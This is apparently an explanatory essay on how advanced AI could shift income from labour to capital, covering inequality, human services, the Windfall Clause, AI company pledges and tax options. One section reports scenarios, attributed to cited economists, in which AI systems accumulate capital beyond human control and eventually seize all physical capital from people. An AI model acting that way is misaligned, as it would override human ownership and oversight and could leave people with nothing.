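AI might take a while to replace nearly all work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. That made the computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of 8 billion people. If copying a worker took as much computing as a brain does, labour's share could stay close to 100% for years after AI had learned to do every job. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, it would overtake humanity's combined brainpower 26 to 37 years after 2023.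 But a program can do a job without imitating a brain. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing capacity. If work such as accountancy can also be done with far less computing than a brain uses, AI could replace nearly all work much sooner.

Some people would keep supplementary jobs that no computer does, but these jobs offer less protection than they seem to. In Restrepo's account, they are not automated because so many people are available to do them that the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. A hotel would replace a porter if his wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to do his job.

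Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AI. Suppose a representative few thousand of them moved to an island and produced everything as people did before AI. They would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, their pay on the mainland equals the output the mainland would lose if they left. If that were less than they could produce on the island, moving them would raise total output. An efficient economy has no such gains left to make, so total wages must be at least as high as before.

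Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the islanders would have to compete for these with the owners of AI. The table with fixed capital shows the result. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and income from such resources would still rise, and in the table it does, from 0.67 to 1.23 and then to 4.64. A farmer who owns her land would be fine, but a tenant farmer would lose most of his wage and pay a much higher rent.

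How individual wages change depends on whether computing power or the know-how to automate work is in short supply. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to tasks that haven't been automated. If compute is plentiful and each software breakthrough is used immediately, pay can jump up or down. Workers who earn a premium because only they can do some essential task can't avoid a final drop in pay. Once software can do that task, their pay falls to the cost of the compute, and they have no other task to move to.

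### From unequal wealth to unequal incomes

Restrepo leaves open who owns the compute. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made ownership the subject of their December 2025 essay. They take their argument from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

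Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They compare the rich to a few families who own all the oases in a desert. A family that digs another well earns more. But if all the families keep digging, water gets so cheap that their combined income falls, and everyone who drinks it gains. Capital has worked roughly this way because it complemented human work, so inequality caused by saving tended to correct itself.

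With full automation the correction stops, because machines remain useful however few people there are to operate them. If everybody owned the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, the coefficient for wealth, as capital's share of income approached 100%.

But people own different mixes of assets. An ordinary house, the main asset of many poorer households, plays no part in making chips or robots. The scarcity of the land under it may not protect the owner, since most of a house's value comes from the building and the neighbourhood. Land without these can be so cheap that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares, which belong mostly to the rich, would gain more from automation than houses would. Start-ups would probably gain the most, and their ownership is even more concentrated.

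Trammell and Patel suggest that if AI replaces nearly all work, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 figure is illustrative rather than calculated, but it is plausible given who owns shares now. It also rests on the generous assumptions that everyone saves the same fraction of their income, earns the same return, faces the same tax rate and never suffers a shock to their wealth.

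If people save at different rates, the wealth gap between them keeps growing. Suppose two sisters each inherit $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. One spends half her returns, so her fortune grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth, so hers grows by 18%. After fifty years, the first has about $117 million and the second about $3.9 billion. In today's economy, saving by people like the second sister would push down the return on capital and push up wages, but in a fully automated economy it would do neither.

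Large investors also tend to earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, because a big fund can hire better managers and choose from more investments. The fastest growth often happens in young private companies, which ordinary savers can't buy into. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might help small savers pool their money and judge such companies for themselves, but they doubt that it would close the gap in returns.

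New fortunes have so far diluted old ones, because founders who may have started with nothing get rich by taking business from firms that other people own. If AI systems start the companies instead, people can no longer get rich this way, and nobody can rebuild a squandered fortune from wages. Rich parents therefore have good reason to put their money in trusts that stop their heirs from spending it. Even if everyone saves at the same rate, differences in risk-taking eventually leave almost all wealth with people who follow the Kelly rule, which means investing to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. This rule balances fast growth against the danger of going bust.

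All of this concerns the gap between people, and it could all be true while Restrepo's accountant earns $40 an hour for ever and goods get cheaper every year. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth, and no ageing or death, in a world where other people owned galaxies. But he thinks people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into political power. That fear is harder to dismiss than objections to the gap itself, since a population that depends on a few owners' goodwill can lose its thousandfold gain.

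### Whether capital would keep accumulating

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income. He thinks that share could approach 100% only if capital grew without limit or if people and machines were perfect substitutes, and he denies that capital would grow without limit.

People save only if the return makes up for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year. The machines they invest in must also earn back the value they lose, and AI hardware loses value fast because next year's model is better. If a chip loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, it has to earn 33%. For capital to grow for ever, each new machine must earn this required return, however many machines already exist. If returns ever drop below it, accumulation stops, with capital's share at perhaps 70 or 80%. Rapid progress in AI therefore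 encourages accumulation by making machines better substitutes for people, but also discourages it by making last year's machines obsolete.

Obsolescence probably slows the growth of AI less than Albrecht suggests. A chip loses value because a newer one does more for the same money. A company that spends a constant $1 billion a year on replacements therefore gets more computing power each year, even if the dollar value of its equipment never rises. In the tables above, labour's share falls because the quantity of AI rises, regardless of the chips' resale value.

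Scarce land or energy is a better reason to expect accumulation to stop, but such a limit doesn't necessarily protect workers. In the table with fixed capital, a third of income goes to a resource that never grows, and labour's share still drops below 1%.

Even if Albrecht is right about capital's eventual share of income, much of the argument about inequality still holds. If 70% of national income went to capital, and ownership of capital were as concentrated as that of listed shares is now, the wealthiest 1% of Americans would receive about 38% of national income from capital alone. But if he is right, everyone else would still have substantial labour income to live on, which governments could tax. He also thinks that taxing capital during the transition would lower wages.

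The economist Garett Jones has described two ways in which capital's share of income, rather than labour's, could fall to zero. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents them as a thought experiment, not a forecast. In the first, people and capital remain complements for as long as the economy serves human beings, as in the bus trip described in the last section. In the second, AI is a perfect substitute for people but becomes so abundant that, like air, it is free.

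Zvi objects that if machines are free and can do whatever a worker does, nobody will pay the worker. He is right, but most of what people buy would then be nearly free too, and owning machines would earn nothing. Air is free because people already have as much as they can use. Compute would become free only if everyone likewise ran out of uses for it, which Restrepo assumes never happens.

### Work that people want other people to do

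Some economists deny the earlier premise that machines could supply a close substitute for everything. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but concertgoers pay partly to hear a person play. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas calls the part of the economy where people value human involvement the relational sector. He expects a growing share of spending to move there as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, much as workers once moved from farms to factories and offices. When Patel interviewed him and Trammell in June 2026, Imas said he expected value to end up in this sector because human beings are naturally scarce.

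Fortune (2026) reports that in a study by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good when they learned that a random group of others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller if AI had helped make the product, because people saw AI-made things as easy to reproduce.

The first result is about exclusivity, which doesn't need a human maker, since the owner of a robot workshop could produce ten vases and destroy the mould. The second result suggests that buyers might not believe the vases were limited to ten, or might not care. But both experiments measure what people will pay for particular products now, while the labour share depends on how very rich people would divide all their spending.

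Trammell set out the best theoretical case for Imas's side, and then argued against it, in a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These people place little value on human services and could live well without them. Machine-made goods can give them up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services only 1. But they eventually have enough of what machines make, and someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food would give up a lot of it for a concert ticket. Consumers will pay for each good in proportion to the satisfaction that a little more of it brings. If there is always one unit of human services per person, those services receive 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when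 there are five and 99% when there are ten.

Restrepo's result assumes that enough compute can replicate a service, so it does not hold when buyers want a human being to provide it. He doubts that many buyers would insist on a human. He suggests that a parent with a sick child would hardly refuse a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

Trammell has several other reasons to doubt that human services would take over the economy:

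- Human work would not be the only scarce thing. Beaches, antiques, minerals and newly invented products would also be in limited supply, and mining alone is 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6%.
- Some spending has no natural limit. In a war or a lawsuit, what counts is having more than the other side, and a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy minds as possible never has enough capital.
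- Enjoying a human service takes time, and the alternatives keep improving. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling on slow, bumpy horses even if the ride were free.
- Inventors keep coming up with new things for capital to do. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. They bought cars and phones instead.
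- The very rich may compete over who owns the most productive assets, and two people racing each other up the wealth rankings could in principle be enough to push capital's share towards 100%.

The point about invention has the most evidence. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than 20% today, because other companies developed hundreds of alternatives. Trammell also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

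Both examples come from a world in which it rarely mattered much who made something. It does matter in chess, where computers have played better than any human for decades and people still spend more on watching humans. The argument about time can also support the opposite conclusion, since many people would happily spend a free afternoon with a friend, a coach or a good barber for the company. Trammell accepts that demand for human services will slow the fall in labour's share, and calls his case against a lasting effect a collection of arguments of varying rigour. Neither side has data on how people would spend a hundred times their present income.

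Even a high labour share might not help most workers. If the money went mainly to a few star musicians and footballers, the typical person's wages could still shrink towards zero as a share of the economy. For Imas's relational sector to spread income as wages do now, rich customers would have to keep wanting millions of ordinary carers, cooks and teachers even after machines became better at the job.

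### AI systems that control capital

All of these arguments assume that people own the machines. Zvi considers this the weakest premise in Trammell and Patel's essay. He agrees that it is "basic math" that inequality grows without limit if people keep their capital, control it and can rely on property rights forever. But he sees no good reason to expect any of these three conditions to hold once AI outthinks everyone. If AI systems are allowed to own property, those tasked with earning the highest return will end up with most of it. If they aren't, he thinks it becomes hard for them to do business or for the property system to work.

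An AI system could gain control of capital legally. Growiec and colleagues describe managers who hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors that do so make higher profits. Courts or legislatures might grant AI systems legal personhood, or the systems might act through people who sign whatever they are given. American charitable foundations, for example, typically have to spend 5% of their assets a year. If one with AI trustees earned 20% a year and spent the minimum, it would grow by about 15% a year, and no human would own it or have a claim on its income.

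A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay adds that ordinary investors might not keep up. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets that no index fund yet covers, and the AI systems trading them would have more information about them than any person. People could lose most of the world's capital through a long series of voluntary sales at bad prices.

Growiec and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, which they call a dual economy, AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. Suppose the AI systems start with 1% of all capital and increase it by 25% a year, while people's capital grows by 5%. After about 26 years the AI systems would own half of all capital. People would be around three and a half times as rich as at the start, provided that the AI systems hadn't bought up the land and energy that people need. The human share would keep shrinking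 towards zero, and almost none of the economy's very fast growth would reach human households.

Redistribution among people would still matter, because a poor family could live better on a share of a rich family's capital, but it could cover only the income that people still received. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among people might even decline, since the human economy would carry on much as before alongside the booming AI economy. A government that watched only its citizens' Gini coefficient could therefore conclude that things were going well. For citizens, income that goes to an autonomous AI is no different from income that goes to a foreign owner. To redistribute that income, a government would have to tax the AI systems themselves and be strong enough to collect.

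In the second outcome, the AI systems stop respecting human property and take all physical capital, perhaps because the two economies come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. They would then decide what people receive, which could be nothing. Growiec and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis of taxes and payments because neither would have any effect. It would make no difference whether a country had shared out its capital equally or one family had owned everything, because the AI systems would not recognise anyone's ownership.

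## Whether the gains could spread without new laws

As long as humans keep control of the machines, the gains from AI could reach people who don't own any, even without new laws. Competition could lower prices, households could save and become owners, and AI companies or their founders could give money away.

### Cheaper goods

Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document, of which $80 goes to the translator and $20 to everything else. Then an AI model becomes available that can do the translating at a cost of $2. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge the agency just under $80, and its owners get almost all of the $78 saving. If several companies sell equally good models, they undercut one another until the price is close to $2, and the agency gets the saving. Customers benefit only if agencies also compete, which pushes the price of a document down towards $22.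 A town's only private hospital, by contrast, could halve its costs with AI and leave its bills unchanged.

AI companies are competing hard. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun cutting the prices of some of their models, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. The same Macedonian news report puts OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 at about $35 billion. OpenAI is expected to spend about $45 billion more than it takes in this year, and $40 billion more next year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It is therefore spending roughly $2.30 for every dollar customers pay. Much of this buys computing capacity for later, so OpenAI isn't necessarily selling each answer at a loss, but for now investors are covering a large part of its costs.

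Investors in AI companies will eventually want their money back. If weaker companies run out of cash, the survivors can raise prices, and a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars to challenge them. Competition law can stop AI companies from merging or fixing prices, but it can't give a new competitor that much money.

When AI replaces only some workers, lower prices spread the gains widely, because most people still have wages to spend. The translator is worse off unless she finds similar pay elsewhere, but millions of other people can have their letters translated for less.

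Under full replacement, the price of human work falls along with the price of goods. If AI halves the cost of everything, including the work an accountant does, her employer will pay her half as much, and she can buy only what she could before. The wage tables in the last section already allow for cheaper goods, because they measure pay in output rather than dollars. Where people and AI were perfect substitutes, the wage stayed at 0.50 while output rose fiftyfold. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, an essay by Huang and Manning in the magazine Noema, describes such a future, in which costs and wages plummet together and most people struggle to benefit from the abundance.

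Some things, such as rent and energy, may not get cheaper. If AI made everything else 90% cheaper, a household that now spends $4,000 a month, including $1,600 on rent and energy, could buy the same things for $1,840. If it still earned $4,000, it would be more than twice as well off. If its pay fell by more than 54%, it would be worse off, and below $1,600 it couldn't cover its rent and energy.

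Rents might also rise. Households with an extra $2,160 a month could spend it outbidding one another for the same flats, and data centre owners would want land and electricity too. But robots could build houses and power stations cheaply, and people without jobs wouldn't need to live near an employer. Housing could well become cheap wherever there is spare land and permission to build. It would stay expensive where people most want to live and where local governments refuse to allow more homes.

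Lower prices multiply whatever income a person already has. Someone with no income can't pay $1,840 a month, or even $18.

### Private saving

A household that owns shares can gain from AI even if none of its members has a job. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, proposes personal savings accounts that would earn people investment income and support them through long spells of unemployment. Where people already save a lot, the government could let them withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early once it had announced a prolonged rise in unemployment. One reason the paper gives for choosing savings over private insurance is that insurers would struggle to cover a shock that hit so many people at once.

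The proposal is for a moderate scenario, in which unemployment rises for a time and most displaced workers then find new jobs. Someone who earns $40,000 a year, saves a tenth of it each year and gets a 5% return has about $50,000 after ten years. That would replace her pay for 15 months, long enough to retrain. If AI had taken over all work, she would need an income for life, and $50,000 earning 5% would bring in only $2,500 a year.

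At the higher return of 20% used in the earlier example of the two sisters, ten years of the same saving would produce about $104,000, which would bring in $21,000 a year. A person of modest means who started early and chose the right assets might therefore be able to live on capital in a fully automated economy. But the median net worth in the poorest quarter of American households is $1,700, which would bring in $340 a year at the same rate.

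Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues show that this problem is common across rich countries. On average, the bottom 40% of the population holds 3% of household wealth. In the twelve countries with suitable data, the highest-earning fifth of households typically saves 30 to 50% of its disposable income. In most of those countries, the lowest-earning fifth spends more than it receives. Making these households save more could harm them, since they would have to cut back on essentials.

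The paper therefore suggests subsidies or tax breaks for poorer savers, and possibly compulsory employer contributions. Israel, for example, made pension saving compulsory for the self-employed and reduced taxes for those on lower incomes. These measures need legislation, so the part of the plan that would help people with nothing to save still depends on politics. Voluntary schemes can also have very low take-up. Unemployment insurance is optional for self-employed people in Austria, and only about 0.43% of them join.

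Workers can also become owners through their employer. Huang and Manning give the example of Mondragon, a Spanish federation of worker cooperatives. When a cooperative automates, the savings can go to the people whose work it automated. This doesn't help a graduate whom no firm has hired, or someone whose firm goes bankrupt because a competitor automated first.

People can save in any of these ways only while they still have wages. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that people with little saved during the transition might be unable to support themselves afterwards.

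### The Windfall Clause

People who own nothing could still receive donations. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for instance by supporting people who had lost their jobs. The amount each company owed would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

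| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax bands, so a company always keeps more if it earns more. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.4 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit, or about $61 for each of the 8 billion people alive today.

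World output is now well over $100 trillion a year, so no company would owe anything until its annual profits passed $100 billion. OpenAI hopes to reach about $100 billion in revenue in 2027, when it would still be spending more cash than it takes in.

The amount owed under the Clause also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. A single company with profits equal to 18% of world output would owe about a third of them, but twenty companies with profits of 0.9% each would together owe less than 1% of the same total. Competition could also remove the windfall altogether by lowering the price of AI, which would leave AI companies with no windfall to donate. The Clause is therefore most useful where competition has failed to lower prices.

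O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows company directors to make such a promise, even though they normally have to act in the company's interest, because courts give managers wide discretion over donations and judge their decisions by what was known at the time. They calculate that the promise would have cost a company $649 million in expected present value if, in 2019, it had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion. (Discounting at their 10% rate from 2060 gives nearer $1 billion.) Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year, or $414 million in the 2010 dollars that the paper uses for its other figures. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

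This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost by the same method would be about $13 billion, which shareholders would be much more likely to challenge. A company can therefore justify signing most easily while few people expect the promise to cost it anything.

Enforcing the promise could be harder still. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, describes how a company might escape it. Courts don't award damages for losses they consider remote speculation, and a judge may find it outlandish that a company is about to earn more than 1% of world output until it does. Courts can sometimes order a company to keep its promise, but not if the promise was a pure gift, or if keeping it would break a contract with an outsider who had acted in good faith. A company could therefore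 sell its almost finished AI to a buyer that had never signed the Clause. Breaking the promise and risking a lawsuit would often be cheaper than paying. Promising shares instead of profits would partly solve the problem, because English courts consider some shares irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

Some critics would rather tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a company can sign the Clause without waiting for a political majority, and the donations could go to people in countries that have no power to tax the windfall.

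Huang and Manning criticise both the Clause and universal basic income for redistributing only after wealth has concentrated. By then, the people who control AI may be too powerful for anyone else to make them pay. Huang and Manning would instead spread skills, computing power and ownership beforehand. The Clause sets the terms in advance, but the company still holds the money when payment is due, which is when it is richest and has the most to gain by refusing. Most of their proposals, such as public computing infrastructure and sovereign wealth funds, need governments to act early.

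### What AI companies and founders have pledged

The largest commitments so far are in shares. The values below come from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), an article about Anthropic's stock market listing in November.

| Donor | Approximate value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
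| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (end of 2025) | The non-profit already holds the stake and controls the company |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund that it wholly owns, with no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's employees, with company matching | $70 billion | Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
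| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | They have pledged 80% of their shares, but can withdraw the pledge |

Little of this money has reached anyone yet. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and granted about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year for medical research, jobs, AI safety and community programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). It has since approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元*, 2026). A larger commitment of $25 billion has no time frame (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The 5% spending rule mentioned earlier would require it to give away over $8 billion a year, but the rule doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation is not a private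 foundation.

The founders' pledge is the least secure. Anthropic describes it in its stock market filing as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, and Canelakes reports that the founders haven't settled when, how much or to whom they will give. Its value also depends on the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would have made the same pledge worth about $21 billion. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis says he thinks the promise and peril of AI may make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones, but that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

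Even if the donors kept their word, the sums would be small next to wages. The four commitments add up to about $423 billion. Spending 5% of that a year would provide $21 billion, or about $62 per American, while Americans' after-tax personal income totals about $23 trillion. The donors also don't plan to hand the money out as income. A cure for Alzheimer's disease could be worth more to many families than a cheque, but they would still need an income to cover their living expenses.

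Shares do gain value as the company grows. If OpenAI's profits ever reached a tenth of American national income, a 26% stake would entitle the Foundation to 2.6% of national income, enough to make a real difference to poor households. That would require AI companies to keep the gains. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the gains go instead to owners of chips and robots, who may have pledged nothing. The Foundation's board would also decide who got the money. One critic, quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, questions whether the Foundation is independent of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

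### An agreement among the rich

Rich owners might keep giving if they expected it of one another. Trammell and Ho call this a philanthropic equilibrium. For example, if ten families owned all the robots and depended on trade with each other, each might give 2% of its income to the rest of the population because the other nine would stop trading with any family that didn't, so no family could gain by stopping alone.

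But all ten would be richer if they agreed to stop paying together. A crisis or a private meeting could end the payments, and the people living on them would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement. They note that taxation also works partly because the rich support a system that punishes any one of them who cheats. But courts and collectors enforce taxes, and in a democracy the people who benefit can vote.

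### The laws behind voluntary sharing

Even without new laws, all of this depends on governments enforcing existing ones. Competition law keeps rival AI companies from agreeing on a price, and company law stops majority owners from taking small savers' shares. OpenAI's charitable stake is also partly the result of work by public officials. The company had explored ending its non-profit's control, but kept it in the 2025 restructuring after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that led to several changes, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

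While people still earn wages, competition could spread much of the gains, and some displaced workers could live on savings until their next job. Governments would mainly have to enforce existing law and help those who lost out. If AI did nearly all work, a person with no savings would depend on donors, who could stop giving. Fortune reports that the options Anthropic lists for disruption on that scale include basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company equity.

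## Taxing an economy with little paid work

Governments would need revenue to support people without jobs, but they now get much of it by taxing wages, which those people would no longer earn. They could instead tax spending, profits, wealth, land or machines. Economists disagree about which to tax first, partly because some mainly want to pay everyone an income and others mainly want to stop a few people from owning nearly everything.

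### Why revenue lags behind output

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Suppose a country produces $100 of output, of which workers receive $60, and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. The government collects $24. If automation raises output to $112 and cuts workers' share to 55%, the government collects about $26. Revenue rises by 8.5% while output rises by 12%, so tax revenue becomes a smaller share of output.

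Whether this leads to bigger deficits depends on how much governments expand public services. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services such as health care and education, and output grows by 12%. If governments expand services as much as their richer citizens want, deficits grow by nearly 1% of output. If governments provide only what they did before, deficits shrink by 1.5% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but citizens would want them to grow by 11.3%. The added deficit is over three times as large in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because countries differ in how much more they tax labour than capital.

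American projections depend on public spending in a similar way. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% three decades later. It then adds faster growth from AI and assumes no change in policy.

| Who gains from AI | Extra GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
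|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the extra growth | 0% | 175% of GDP |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% |
| Only the top fifth of households | 16% | 126% |
| Only the top fifth, and the number of workers falls by 2% | 16% | about 126% |
| Only capital owners in the top fifth, and the number of workers falls by 6% | 35% | 126% |

Dynan and colleagues find that doubling the extra growth would not reduce the debt any further if it all went to owners of capital, because they assume a tax rate of only 15% on this income. They reach that rate by averaging about 10% on new investments that just cover their costs with 28% on existing assets and unusually high profits, then subtracting something for evasion. If the government taxed the same income at 25.9%, the average federal rate for the top fifth of households, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

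Even the improvements in the table may not last. When everyone gains, debt ends up 39 points lower, and 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that this improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has for decades kept most spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP.

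None of these scenarios comes close to full replacement. If labour's share of national income starts at 60%, it is still about 44% in the last scenario.

### The most that a wage tax can raise

A government could tax the remaining wages more heavily, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

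(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly work responds to tax. With ε = 0.5, a 50% tax makes people work about 29% less.

The numerator is labour's share of output, which is the whole tax base. The denominator accounts for the work that people stop doing because of the tax. A higher tax rate τ takes more of each dollar earned but reduces total earnings, which are proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue peaks at τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

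| Capital's share (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 1% |

These rates are limits rather than recommendations. When capital's share is a third, a 75% tax would halve the hours people work. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. By this formula, a wage tax alone could not raise that much once capital's share passed 71%. Even Brian Albrecht, who doubts that capital will ever receive all income, thinks its share might reach 70 or 80%.

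Output might also be much larger by then. If it had grown more than about fivefold, 9.5% of it would be worth more than 50% of output today, which could be plenty to keep everyone fed and housed. The tax would do much less to narrow the gap between rich and poor, because it would not apply to the 90% of income that went to capital.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood's first choice is a tax on consumption, such as Europe's value-added tax (VAT), that funds equal payments to everyone.

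The main advantage of a consumption tax is that it doesn't discourage saving. Suppose a woman has $1,000, which she can spend now or invest for a year at 5%. With a 25% tax on top of shop prices, she can buy goods worth $800 now or $840 next year, so waiting still gets her 5% more. If the government instead takes 40% of her investment income, she can buy goods worth $1,000 now or $1,030 next year, so waiting gets her only 3% more.

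Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to taxing wages and the wealth people already have at t/(1 + t). A 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on each. The wage part discourages work, so replacing a wage tax with a consumption tax makes little difference to workers in a partly automated economy. The wealth part discourages nothing, because people have already saved that wealth. If nobody earns wages, only the tax on existing wealth is left, and in the model even an extremely high rate does no damage.

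In an imaginary village of ten people, one person owns all the machines and receives the whole income of $1 million a year. The government taxes spending and divides the proceeds equally among all ten, and everyone spends all the money they have. The table shows what they can buy, valued at prices before tax.

| Consumption tax | The owner | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
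| 37.5% | $755,000 | $27,000 |
| 100% | $550,000 | $50,000 |
| 900% | $190,000 | $90,000 |

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5% would raise as much as all American taxes do now, since revenue is about 25% of GDP and consumption about two thirds. A flat tax on personal income would have to be about 31% to raise the same amount. But that revenue already pays for schools, pensions and the army, so a large new payment to everyone would need a higher rate. The rate would also have to rise if the rich saved more. If consumption fell to a third of GDP, raising 25% of GDP would take a tax of 75%.

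The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl thinks most countries are better prepared for this than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that VAT is already common. Americans can also deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, which makes their income tax resemble a progressive consumption tax for most households. He expects fairly low rates to be enough if AI brings abundance.

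High consumption tax rates would cause problems that the model leaves out. Shops and customers would have more reason to hide sales, and people would do more for themselves, such as washing up by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments may again find it worthwhile to tax different goods at different rates, which most tax economists now advise against. A sudden switch to consumption taxes could also seem unfair. Someone who had paid income tax all her working life and retired just before the change would pay tax again when she spent her savings.

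### Taxing the return on capital

A tax on the ordinary return to capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, discourages saving, and its effect compounds over time. If savings earn 5% a year, a 40% tax on the return cuts what a saver can buy after 30 years by 44%. If they earn 20%, which might be normal in a fully automated economy, the same tax cuts it by 87%.

Lower saving could also do a different kind of damage if machines fully replace human labour. Trammell and Patel point out that growth now depends mainly on labour-saving technology, so a lower saving rate doesn't permanently slow it. Once machines can build more machines without people, lower saving means slower growth year after year.

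Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax capital income only to supplement the consumption tax, if evasion or other problems kept that tax too low. A small tax on capital income would then be worthwhile because it would take money mainly from the rich and barely change how much anyone saved.

Weinzierl sees more merit in taxing capital income. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and profits, despite the standard theoretical case against doing so. He thinks these taxes help people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, and that this may be worth far more than the lost investment. A government could start with the taxes it already has. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal to raise the top rate of income tax and the corporate tax rate, and to end the American rule that lets heirs avoid tax on the rise in an asset's value before they inherited it.

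### Taxing wealth and inheritances

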